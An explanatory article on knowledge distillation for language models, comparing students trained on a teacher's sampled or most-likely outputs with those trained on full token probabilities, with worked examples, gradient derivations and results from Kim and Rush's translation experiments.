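# How much of a teacher model survives in its sampled tokens, compared with its full token probabilities

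## What a teacher model can hand to a student

Distillation, or knowledge distillation, trains one machine-learning model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Engineers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model behave like a large, expensive one, but the teacher can also be smaller than the student. In *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024) used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters as the teacher to speed up the training of one with 2.8 billion.

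A student model can train on text that the teacher wrote, as it would on any other text, or on the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token at each point in a text. The probabilities contain more information about the teacher than the text does. How much more depends on exactly what the teacher's owner releases and how the text was produced.

### From a prefix to probabilities

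Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Given a prefix, meaning the prompt and whatever text has followed it so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write, it picks one token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process. This is next-token prediction, and it makes the probability of a whole text $x_1,\dots,x_n$ a product of the probabilities at each step:

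$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Suppose a teacher has a vocabulary of only three tokens. After the prefix "For lunch she had a bowl of", it gives "soup" a probability of 0.7, "rice" 0.2 and "noodles" 0.1. These three probabilities, which many papers call soft labels, are the teacher's full distribution at that position. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and the full distribution has a probability for each of them at every position in the text.

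The network does not put out probabilities directly. Its last layer produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give the distribution in the example, because their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities therefore determine the logits up to that constant: $z_i=\log p_i+c$.

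Dividing the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax makes the distribution flatter or sharper:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At 0.5, they become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "soup" approaches 1, so "temperature zero" in practice means always taking the most likely token.

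Training needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ are from the teacher's probabilities $p$. Three related quantities come up constantly. Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

For the teacher in the example it is 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be zero if the teacher were certain of the next token, and 1.10 if all three tokens were equally likely. Cross-entropy averages the student's negative log-probabilities, weighted by the teacher's probabilities:

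$$H(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$$

A student that gives the three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a cross-entropy of 0.89 with this teacher. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of that figure due to the mismatch between the two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence here is 0.085, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, calculated before rounding. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so a student that minimizes the cross-entropy also minimizes the KL divergence. This version, with the teacher's distribution first, is called the forward KL divergence. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL divergence, which is 0.092 here.

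Ordinary training on text uses the same cross-entropy with a "one-hot" target, which puts a probability of 1 on the token that comes next in the text and 0 on all the others. The cross-entropy then reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that token. If the text goes on with "rice", the student's loss is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20, and the probabilities of the other two tokens are not used. Token-level distillation replaces the one-hot target with the teacher's full distribution at each position. Rawat and colleagues note that in practice people usually train on a weighted mixture of the two losses.

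### Knowledge in the small probabilities

The term "knowledge distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), as the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) notes. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown in 2006 that a single small model could learn what a large group of models had learned, and Hinton and colleagues credit them for the idea.

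*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) uses image classification as its main example. A classifier that sees a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ratio of these probabilities reveals something about how the model generalizes that the label "BMW" leaves out. Similarly, a classifier of handwritten digits might give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and give another image the reverse. Those figures show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. Later writers, including Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, call this "dark knowledge", a phrase that does not appear in the 2015 paper.

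Probabilities that small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy, so training barely pushes the student to match them. Caruana's group avoided this problem by training the student to match the logits instead. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both teacher and student during training, then set it back to 1 afterwards. At a temperature of 20, which they used in one experiment with digits, the one-in-a-million 3 ends up with about half the probability of the 2, and the one-in-a-billion 7 with a little over a third, so both now affect the student's training. They also showed that their method becomes equivalent to matching logits at very high temperatures.

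All of this depends on the student having access to the teacher's small probabilities. In text sampled from a language model, a token with probability one in a million appears about once in a million draws.

### Five forms of release

The table shows what the student receives at the end of "For lunch she had a bowl of" under each form of release.

| Form of release | What the student receives | What stays unknown |
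|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | soup 0.7, rice 0.2, noodles 0.1 | Nothing at this position |
| Top few probabilities (here two) | soup 0.7, rice 0.2 | How the other 0.1 divides among the remaining tokens |
| One sampled token with its probability | for instance, rice 0.2 | How the other 0.8 divides |
| One sampled token alone | for instance, rice | All the probabilities |
| Most likely token alone | soup | All the probabilities |

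Because the example vocabulary has only three tokens, the 0.1 missing from the second row must belong to "noodles". In a real vocabulary, many thousands of tokens share the missing probability, and training the student requires an assumption about how it is divided among them.

The last two rows each contain a single word, but repeating the query gives different results. A thousand random draws from the same prefix would contain roughly 700 soups, 200 rices and 100 noodles, so the counts approximate the teacher's probabilities. A thousand requests for the most likely token would return "soup" every time, and would do the same if the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Random draws have less of an advantage in practice, because a student seldom gets many from one prefix. Long texts rarely share more than their opening words, so at most positions the student sees a single draw.

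The literature uses the word "hard" for several of these things. For Hinton and colleagues, a hard target is the correct label in the training data, which need not come from the teacher. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) defines a hard label as one token sampled from the teacher's distribution, but later describes hard labels as pushing the student towards the teacher's single preferred token. That description fits the most likely token better, since a sample from the teacher in the example differs from that token three times in ten. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, trained their students on the output of beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence as a whole. They called training on the teacher's whole outputs sequence-level distillation, a term that now covers random samples as well.

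Whether a student gets text or probabilities is often a commercial decision by the teacher's provider. *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide by OpenAI, describes an interface that returned the log probability of each output token, along with up to five of the most likely alternatives. Many providers of closed models do not expose logits, according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), so their customers have to work with text. Text has the practical advantage that any model can read it, whereas comparing the teacher's and student's full distributions token by token requires a shared vocabulary or a mapping between the two vocabularies.

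### Prefix, supply and decoding

Descriptions of a distillation method often don't separate the form of release from two other choices, which are who wrote the prefix and how whoever wrote the text picked its tokens.

The prefix can come from a corpus, the teacher or the student. When Rawat and colleagues distilled their small model into the larger one, the text came from an existing corpus and the teacher only supplied its probabilities at each position. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 trained students on solutions that the teacher wrote. According to *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026), the makers of Qwen3 and GLM-5 included a stage, usually called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher scores each token. This is appealing because a student in use has to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes,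 and the teacher's text does not show how to continue after a mistake that the teacher would not have made.

Whether the student or the teacher writes the prefix also affects the student's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues distilled two Qwen3 models into a much smaller one on mathematics problems, changing one setting at a time. For the same number of training steps, student-written prefixes raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points over teacher-written ones. They also require more computation, because the student has to generate new text throughout training, whereas a teacher's texts and logits can be stored and reused.

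Who writes the text and what the student receives at each position are separate choices. A teacher-written text may come with the teacher's full distributions, a few probabilities, or neither. Student-written prefixes are possible even when the teacher provides only text, because the student can begin an answer and the teacher can finish it. Song and Zheng note more generally that a training objective specifies what to predict at a prefix, but not where the prefix comes from.

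Decoding is the procedure that picks the tokens of a text. It may sample from the teacher's distribution, sample after a change of temperature, or search for the most likely output. Greedy decoding searches by taking the top token at every step, while beam search keeps several candidate sequences at once. Decoding always affects which prefixes the student sees. It also affects what the student learns about the teacher's probabilities at each prefix, unless the student receives the full distributions. For example, samples at a temperature of 0.5 contain "soup" 91 times in a hundred, and a student trained on them alone will learn to be more confident than the teacher is at a temperature of 1.

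Papers do not always distinguish sampled outputs from those generated without random sampling. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* defines the objective for learning from "sampled demonstrations", but DeepSeek-V3.2 generated one of its two sets of demonstrations at temperature zero, where no random draw takes place.

Someone may also filter the text after decoding, keeping only outputs that pass a check. The remaining samples no longer follow the teacher's distribution. If a filter rejects every completion that begins with "soup", the teacher's most likely token, two thirds of the completions left for the student begin with "rice" and one third with "noodles". "Rice" is still twice as common as "noodles", as it was in the teacher's distribution.

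This raises two questions. The first is how much of the teacher's distribution a student can recover from samples alone, including whether it can recover the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in some usable form and how much text that takes. The second is whether a student can pick up a trait of the teacher from samples after a filter has removed every mention of that trait. Experiments from 2025 suggest that it sometimes can. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote only continuations of number sequences, and some students trained on those numbers came to name the cat as their favorite animal. (LoRA is a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them.)

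## Why samples and full probabilities aim at the same target

A student trained on random samples from the teacher moves, on average, in the same direction as one trained on the teacher's full distributions. Each sampled token adds noise to the student's step, and a short formula gives the amount. As in the previous section, $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's.

### The gradient at one position

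Training changes a network's weights in small steps chosen to lower the loss. At a given position in a text, the loss depends on the weights only through the student's logits, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to those logits, together called the gradient, determine what the student learns there.

The softmax function makes $\log q_i=z_i-\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising the logit $z_k$ slightly therefore raises $\log q_k$ at a rate of $1-q_k$ and lowers every other $\log q_i$ at a rate of $q_k$. Putting these rates into the cross-entropy gives

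$$\frac{\partial H(p,q)}{\partial z_k}=-p_k(1-q_k)+\sum_{i\neq k}p_i\,q_k=q_k-p_k$$

With the full distribution as the target, the gradient is simply the student's probabilities minus the teacher's. With a single sampled token $y$, the target is the one-hot vector for that token, written $e_y$, and the same calculation gives $q-e_y$. The teacher produces token $i$ with probability $p_i$, so the average of $e_y$ over many draws is $p$, and

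$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\,q-e_y\,]=q-p$$

In the lunch example, the teacher's probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student's were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A negative number in the table means training raises that token's logit.

| Target | soup | rice | noodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sampled "soup" (7 draws in 10) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sampled "rice" (2 in 10) | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
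| Sampled "noodles" (1 in 10) | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

A draw of "rice" pushes the student the wrong way on two of the three tokens. It pushes "soup" down, though the student's probability for it is already too low, and "rice" up, though that probability is already too high. It correctly pushes "noodles" down, but twice as hard as it should. Weighting the three sampled rows by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and adding them gives exactly the top row.

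*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves the identity for classifiers that learn from labels on which people disagree. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the same gradient for language models. The identity holds only for the forward KL divergence. The reverse KL divergence averages over the student's choices, so estimating it requires the teacher's probability for a token that the student picked, which text written by the teacher does not contain.

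### How much noise a sample adds

The student's probabilities $q$ are the same whichever token comes up, so all the noise in $q-e_y$ comes from $e_y$. Its covariance matrix is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_y)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$$

The entries on the diagonal are the variances for the individual tokens, $p_i(1-p_i)$. Their sum is the total variance:

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the lunch example, the three variances are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.46. The squared length of the true gradient is only 0.06 ($0.2^2+0.1^2+0.1^2$), so a gradient estimate from a single draw is mostly noise. Training still works because it averages over many positions. With a batch of 1,000 independent positions like this one, the variance of the average would be 0.00046, far below 0.06.

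If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the total variance is only about 0.02. Ninety-nine draws in a hundred produce the same token, and the one-hot target is then almost the same as the full distribution. A sample therefore loses little where the teacher is nearly certain, as it may be halfway through a long word. It loses most where many continuations are plausible: with $V$ equally likely tokens, the variance is $1-1/V$, which is close to 1 for any realistic vocabulary. (Telling a rare token's probability of 0.01 from 0.03 still takes many draws, since a difference that small produces a very small gradient too.)

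The formula does not contain $q$, so the noise at the logits does not shrink as the student improves. When the student matches the teacher exactly, training on the full distribution gives a gradient of zero, but training on sampled tokens still gives noisy gradients that move the student around its target. A lower learning rate or a larger batch reduces this movement.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh checked the formula's main prediction on trained image classifiers. The variance of the gradient in the last layer closely followed the entropy of each image's labels, with an average rank correlation of 0.94.

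### From single tokens to whole texts

The calculation so far used a fixed prefix. In text generated by the teacher, the prefix is different at every position and consists of the tokens sampled earlier. The chain rule for KL divergence extends the result to this case.

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the teacher and student give to whole texts. Each is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per position:

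$$\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

Averaging the left-hand side over texts from the teacher gives the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts. On the right, the term for position $t$ depends only on the token there and the prefix before it, so everything the teacher writes later drops out. For any given prefix, averaging that term over the teacher's next token gives the ordinary KL divergence at that position. Averaging over the prefixes as well gives

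$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand side is the objective of sequence-level distillation on random samples. The right-hand side is the objective of token-level distillation on prefixes that the teacher wrote. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) sets out this proof, and Zhao and colleagues give another version. Because the two sides are equal for every possible student, they have the same gradients and the same best solutions. The best solution, if the student is capable of it, is to reproduce the teacher's probabilities at every prefix the teacher can produce.

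Fang and colleagues note that the exact sequence-level objective is generally intractable because there are far too many possible texts to sum over. But training needs only an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient, and a text sampled at random from the teacher provides one. The student is trained to raise its log-probability of that text, which doesn't require the teacher's probabilities. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats minimizing the forward KL divergence as equivalent to standard supervised learning on the teacher's samples. This argument doesn't cover the output of beam search, because that output isn't randomly sampled.

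### One set of samples, many epochs

The identity averages over fresh draws, but a real dataset is a fixed set of texts, and training often makes several passes through it, called epochs. Suppose only one text begins "For lunch she had a bowl of", and it continues with "rice". The student receives "rice" at that position in every epoch. A large enough student can lower its loss by memorizing the text and giving "rice" a probability close to 1, although the teacher gave it 0.2. Stored full distributions don't have this problem, because the target is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 every time.

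Gheibi and Ghazizadeh isolated this effect by keeping the target distribution fixed and changing only how they gave the labels to the network. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with votes from many people on what each photograph shows. The distribution of votes for each image served as the teacher's distribution. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on 80% of the images for 200 epochs, then measured the cross-entropy between the human distribution and the network's predictions on the other 20%.

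The two researchers trained one group of networks on each image's full vote distribution. They trained another on one label per image, drawing a new label from that distribution at the start of each epoch, a method they call stochastic label sampling. A third method, "multipass", shuffled each image's actual votes once and then used one vote per epoch, returning to the start of the list when it ran out. They also trained some networks on the majority vote alone, and others on labels sampled from a different image's distribution.

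| Labels the network received | Cross-entropy on held-out images | Accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.510 | 86.9% | 10 |
| One fresh sample per epoch | 0.505 | 87.0% | 10 |
| Individual votes in turn (multipass) | 0.494 | 87.1% | 5 |
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 10 |
| Fresh samples from another image's distribution | 2.297 | 12.0% | 5 |

The differences among the top three rows are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The majority vote lowered accuracy only slightly but made the predicted probabilities much worse.

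Cross-entropy rose when the networks kept each sampled label for longer, from 0.503 with a new draw every epoch to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 with a new draw every 5, 10 and 50 epochs. Over 200 epochs, these schedules give each image 200, 40, 20 and 4 draws, so networks that kept labels for longer also saw fewer different ones. The experiment does not separate the effect of repeating labels from that of seeing fewer of them, but the two also occur together in a fixed dataset of teacher-written text.

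Although the average gradients were equal, the trained networks differed. The loss surface was flatter around the networks trained on fresh samples, with a maximum curvature of 105, compared with 242 for those trained on full distributions. Multipass gave similarly flat solutions with no random draws during training, so sampling noise alone probably isn't the reason. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh cut the number of votes per image to between 5 and 50, single labels did better than the distribution calculated from the same votes, for every method and number of votes they tried. But with only five runs each, none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

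It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, because the networks had only ten classes, saw each image 200 times and learned from human votes rather than from a teacher model. Piskorz and colleagues ran a closer test, distilling a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 1 billion on Countdown, a type of arithmetic puzzle. They first used the full distribution at each position, then repeated the experiments, estimating the forward KL divergence from a single token drawn from the teacher. The main patterns stayed the same. Forward KL still gave higher and steadier accuracy than reverse KL, and it still mattered little whether the teacher or the student had written the prefixes. However, each token was drawn fresh, which requires the teacher to be available throughout training.

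### Sparse targets

Even if a student can represent the teacher perfectly, training on a finite set of samples may leave it with an error that training on full probabilities would remove. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for logistic regression, one of the simplest models that outputs a probability.

The teacher is a binary classifier. Its log-odds for the positive label are a weighted sum of $d$ input features, and the weights are sparse, meaning that only $s$ of them are nonzero. The student has the same form and is trained on $n > d$ examples.

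If the student receives the probabilities, each example gives one exact linear equation in the unknown weights, because a probability of 0.8, for instance, corresponds to log-odds of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. With $d$ independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights, and minimizing the cross-entropy finds that solution. If each example comes with just one sampled label, the weights that best fit the data are no longer the teacher's. All of this error comes from the sampling, since nothing else in the set-up is noisy.

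The size of the error depends on the training method. A method is rotation invariant if rotating all the inputs merely rotates the learned weights with them. Gradient descent on ordinary logistic regression has this property, as do neural networks with a fully connected first layer and a starting point that favors no direction. Such a method cannot exploit the fact that most of the teacher's weights are exactly zero, and it fits some noise in every direction. Ghosh and colleagues show that its excess risk is at least a constant times

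$$\frac{d-1}{n}$$

Excess risk here is the average KL divergence remaining between the teacher's and student's probabilities. The bound still applies if training stops early.

A small change to the student does. It writes each weight as a product of two numbers, $w_i=u_iv_i$, and adjusts both by gradient descent from a small starting value. Weights then grow at a rate proportional to their current size, so the ones that matter pull ahead while the rest stay near zero. With training stopped at the right moment, the error due to sampling is of order

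$$\frac{s\log d}{n}$$

With 10,000 features, five of them relevant, the numerators are 9,999 and about 46, ignoring constants. The full bound for the second method contains a small term that does not shrink as $n$ grows, so the bound alone does not guarantee that the error goes to zero. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 50 features, five of them relevant, the product form reached a lower validation error, and both methods' errors grew with $d$ roughly in line with the theory.

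This is consistent with the identity, because for a fixed number of features the sampling error still disappears as the number of examples grows. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models, whose developers usually train them with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately and so is not rotation invariant. But it shows that how much a student loses by training on samples depends on the assumptions about the teacher built into its training method, as well as on the number of samples.

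### Students that are too small

A student with too few parameters cannot match the teacher everywhere, whichever form of output it trains on. Suppose it has to make the same prediction after two different prefixes. The teacher gives "soup" a probability of 0.9 after the first prefix and 0.5 after the second, and gives the rest to "rice". If the prefixes are equally common, the best single probability the student can give "soup" is 0.7. Samples from the two prefixes also contain 70% "soup" on average, so training on samples leads to the same prediction as training on full distributions.

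The compromise depends on how often each prefix occurs. If the first prefix made up nine tenths of the data, the best single answer would be 0.86. A student with enough capacity would learn 0.9 and 0.5 separately, whatever the mix. The source of the prefixes therefore matters when the student is small, and comparing samples with full distributions is only fair when both use the same prefixes.

The small student also ends up less certain than its teacher. In the balanced case its entropy is 0.61, while the teacher's average entropy over the two prefixes is 0.51. The difference of 0.10 is exactly the KL divergence that the student could not remove. Zucchet and Linderman prove that this equality holds on average for any student with a softmax output that has fully converged under the forward KL divergence. This applies to training on samples as well as on full distributions.

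They tested the prediction on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. Ordinary pretraining has no teacher model, but one can treat the process that produced the text as an implicit teacher that provides only samples. Under the theory, a model's average entropy should then equal its cross-entropy loss on the training data. The two matched closely at every model size after pretraining, and again after fine-tuning when measured on the fine-tuning data. Pretrained models therefore tend to spread some probability over continuations that the data would not contain, rather than being overconfident about the most likely ones.

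### Prefixes from somewhere else

The chain rule requires prefixes sampled from the teacher. When the text comes from a corpus, the teacher can still give its full distribution at every position, as in the experiments by Rawat and colleagues. But the next token in the corpus is not a sample from the teacher, so a student trained on it learns about the corpus. Getting a valid sample requires sampling one token from the teacher after each corpus prefix.

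Generation settings can cause a less visible mismatch. In an experiment on mathematics problems, Piskorz and colleagues generated text from the models at a temperature of 0.7 and a "top-p" of 0.8, which limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least 80%. They compared the two models' full distributions at a temperature of 1, so the student still received the teacher's unaltered probabilities. Training on the text alone would have taught the student a different distribution. In the lunch example, a temperature of 0.7 raises the probability of "soup" from 0.7 to 0.81, which is above the top-p limit, so every draw would be "soup".

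When the student receives the teacher's full distributions, the source of the prefixes can matter little. In their Countdown experiments, the same researchers mixed the teacher's and student's probabilities in varying proportions to generate prefixes ranging from strongly teacher-like to strongly student-like. With the forward KL divergence and the lower of two learning rates, accuracy varied by only 5.2 percentage points across the whole range. But on a harder version of the puzzle that the students had not trained on, student-like prefixes gave an advantage of roughly 10 to 15%.

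The prefixes can also affect which of the teacher's behaviors a student learns. In another test, the teacher had instructions to reason in Spanish. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those that wrote their own prefixes and trained with the reverse KL divergence, which mostly stayed in English. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that after an English beginning, the teacher still assigned reasonable probability to an English continuation, and that reverse KL allowed the student to continue in English.

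### An earlier case for hard labels

The idea that a student could do without the teacher's probabilities is older than this work. In *Distilling Double Descent*, Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021) trained very large image classifiers on part of a dataset, used them to label the rest, and trained smaller students on those labels. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the teacher learned from about 256,000 images and labeled just over a million for the students. In three of their four experiments, small students that saw only the teacher's hard labels made fewer errors than models of the same size trained on the original, smaller set of correct labels, because the extra data more than made up for the teacher's mistakes.

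Students that received the teacher's probabilities did even better in all four experiments. For each image, Cotter and colleagues used the teacher's most probable class as the hard label, rather than a random sample. They measured the error rate, which depends only on the student's top choice, so a student could score perfectly even if it gave that choice a probability of 1 on every image.

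## Training on the single most likely output

The teacher's most likely output is the text equivalent of the top-class labels that Cotter and colleagues used. A student trained on these outputs does not approach the teacher's distribution, no matter how much text it receives. But Kim and Rush found in 2016 that such a student can still write better than one trained on the teacher's probabilities.

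### One translation in place of all of them

Kim and Rush worked on machine translation, where the model reads a source sentence $s$ and writes a translation $x$. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations. With $P$ for the teacher and $Q$ for the student, the loss for one source sentence is

$$-\sum_{x}P(x\mid s)\log Q(x\mid s)$$

The sum has a term for every possible translation. Their vocabulary had 50,000 words, which allows about $10^{47}$ ten-word sequences alone. They therefore treated the teacher as if it gave all its probability to its most likely translation, $\hat{x}$. Every other term then disappears and the loss becomes $-\log Q(\hat{x}\mid s)$, which is ordinary training on one translation per source sentence.

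Finding $\hat{x}$ exactly is also intractable, and greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at every step, may miss it. Suppose that four equally likely words can follow "soup" in the lunch example, while a full stop always follows "rice". Each ending with "soup" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, and the one with "rice" has 0.2. Greedy decoding picks "soup", but the most likely sequence contains "rice". Beam search with two candidates finds that sequence because it keeps both "soup" and "rice" while it computes the next word's probabilities. Kim and Rush kept five candidates and trained the student on the best one. A student trained this way on the lunch sentence would learn to write "rice" every time, although the teacher writes it only two times in ten.

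They note in a footnote that translations sampled randomly from the teacher would also estimate the sum, but that the approximate most likely output worked well in practice. They published no results for sampled translations.

In the English-to-German experiments in "Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation", the teacher's greedy output carried 1.3% of its probability on average, and the five best candidates from beam search carried 2.8% between them. Kim and Rush had expected much of the probability to lie on a single translation, since beam search worked so well in this field. 2.8% is a large share for five sentences among so many possible translations, but training on them still leaves out more than 97% of the teacher's distribution.

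### Better translations from a narrower distribution

The main experiment used four million English–German sentence pairs. The teacher was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before the Transformer. It had four layers of 1,000 units and 221 million parameters, while the student had two layers of 500 units and 84 million parameters.

Kim and Rush scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word on the human translations. Lower perplexity is better.

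| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability of its own greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student without distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |
| Student, both methods | 18.7 | 18.9 | 10.9 | 4.1% |

The paper calls token-level distillation "word-level". Sequence-level distillation raised the student's greedy score by 4.2 points, putting it above the teacher's. But the typical (geometric mean) probability that the student gave to each word of a human translation fell from about 0.12 to 0.04.

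Both can happen together because BLEU scores only one translation per sentence, so a student can do well with a good first choice even if its probabilities for everything else are badly wrong. In the lunch example, a student trained repeatedly on the label "soup" might give the three words probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Its KL divergence from the teacher is 0.59, compared with 0.085 for the untrained student, which gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Both students output "soup" under greedy decoding. More training on the same label increases the divergence further, because the loss keeps falling until "soup" has all the probability.

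The narrower distribution also makes the student's best translation easier to find. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search raised the student's score by 2.9 points without distillation, but by only 0.1 after sequence-level distillation. Distillation improved the beam-search score by 1.4 points, so about two thirds of the improvement under greedy decoding came from no longer needing the search. The student with greedy decoding translated about ten times as many words per second as the teacher with beam search, at nearly the same quality.

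In a related experiment, Kim and Rush fine-tuned the teacher itself, rather than a smaller model, on whichever of its 35 beam-search candidates was closest to the human translation. Its score with greedy decoding rose from 17.7 to 19.6, about what it had previously reached only with beam search, while its perplexity rose from 6.7 to 10.4.

They explain the student's improvement by its ability to concentrate on the region around the teacher's most likely translation instead of using parameters to model every possible one. The last column of the table supports this. The perplexity figures are weaker evidence that the student lost the teacher's distribution, because they measure the student's fit to human translations. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* that a student trained on a teacher's text tends to fit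 human text worse than one trained on human text, even if it is the more capable model. The comparison of top outputs does not have this problem. The student assigned its greedy translation thirteen times the probability that the teacher assigned to its own.

### Whose text the student reads

The two students in the table trained on different text as well as different targets, so the gap between 18.9 with one-hot labels and 15.4 with full distributions can't be attributed to the targets alone. The word-level student trained on human translations, and its targets at each position were the teacher's probabilities and the human translator's next word. The sequence-level student trained on translations that the teacher wrote.

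The student that combined the methods trained on the teacher's translations, as the sequence-level student did, and also received the teacher's full distribution at each position. It scored 0.2 points lower in greedy BLEU than the sequence-level student, but its perplexity was 10.9 rather than 22.7, and its top output held 4.1% of the probability rather than 16.9%. It scored 3.3 points higher than the word-level student, whose loss had the same two parts. Most of the advantage in translation therefore seems to come from the teacher's text, and much of the damage to the distribution seems to come from using one-hot labels alone.

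Adding the full distributions also improved the translations of smaller students. An English–German student with 49 million parameters rose from 18.1 to 18.8 with beam search but fell by 0.2 with greedy decoding. A Thai–English student with 8 million parameters gained 0.9 with greedy decoding and 0.8 with beam search. Kim and Rush concluded that the methods transfer different kinds of knowledge, one about individual words and the other about whole sentences. This explanation fits less well for the 84-million-parameter student, which gained nothing from the combination.

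### Temperature and truncation

Many decoding rules lie between sampling at temperature 1 and taking the most likely output. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) notes that people often sample language models at a lower temperature or with top-p selection. These two rules change the student's target distribution in different ways.

Dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

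$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. In the lunch example, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which rescale to the 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 given earlier. "Soup" was seven times as likely as "noodles" and is now 49 times as likely. Someone who knows the temperature could undo the change by taking square roots and rescaling, but ordinary training on the samples doesn't do this.

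Top-p selection cannot be undone. With a limit of 0.8, the probability of "soup" alone is too low, so the rule keeps "soup" and "rice" and deletes "noodles". The probabilities of the remaining two are rescaled to 0.78 and 0.22. Their ratio is still 3.5 to 1, but the samples contain no information about how likely "noodles" was, and training pushes its probability towards zero. In a real vocabulary, top-p deletes thousands of tokens this way. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens and also deletes the rest.

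Sometimes the developer wants this distortion. *Beyond Single Tokens* describes a method for training diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once, to reproduce a teacher's output after top-p selection. The usual implementation sets the excluded tokens' logits to an enormous negative number, but training on those targets diverged. Lowering the logits by a moderate constant worked, and it leaves the excluded tokens with a small probability.

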